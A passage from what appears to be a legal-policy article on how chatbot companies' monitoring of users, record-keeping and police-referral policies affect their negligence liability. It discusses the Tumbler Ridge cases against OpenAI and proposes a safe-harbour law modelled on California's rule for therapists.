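- the reviewers' notes on the user, their recommendation, and the name and reasons of whoever made the final decision
- test results for the model version that the user had, including known weaknesses and repairs
- the full conversations, with a count of harmful requests that the chatbot answered as well as those it refused
- the steps the company took to stop a banned user from returning.

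American courts generally don't let victims use improvements made after an injury as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. This rule might not protect OpenAI if it loosened its criteria for police referrals before the Tumbler Ridge attack. OpenAI has not made clear whether it did.

Keeping such records reduces users' privacy. In a copyright case, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs without users' names, partly because they might support the company's defence, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). Most of those users had nothing to do with the dispute. The law firm Jones Walker noted that the judge distinguished the logs from secretly recorded telephone calls because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications". A developer could limit the loss of privacy by deleting ordinary conversations on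 a fixed schedule and keeping flagged ones longer, but it must stop deleting relevant records once it expects a lawsuit.

Monitoring can increase a company's liability. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI's flag and its staff's discussions are the victims' best evidence that the company knew about the danger. Courts may also hold a company liable for carelessly performing a protective task it took on voluntarily, if the carelessness increases the danger or others rely on the company to do the task. A developer that promises to notify the police about imminent threats might therefore acquire a duty that a rival that made no such promise does not have.

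Ignorance is still a risky policy. Negligence covers what a company should have known, and Joshi's case rests on the argument that OpenAI ought to have noticed. Courts can also treat deliberate blindness as knowledge. A developer that switched off its monitoring to avoid lawsuits would struggle to justify the decision to a jury after a shooting.

Still, the present law gives companies a poor incentive, because a flag that a reviewer dismisses may look worse in court than no flag at all. To address a similar problem, California law protects therapists from liability for failing to prevent a patient's violence if they make reasonable efforts to tell both the intended victim and the police about a serious threat. Legislators could offer comparable protection to chatbot companies that follow published criteria and record their reasons for reporting or not reporting a user. The protection would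 have to exclude reckless decisions of either kind, or companies would have little reason to avoid reporting harmless users.
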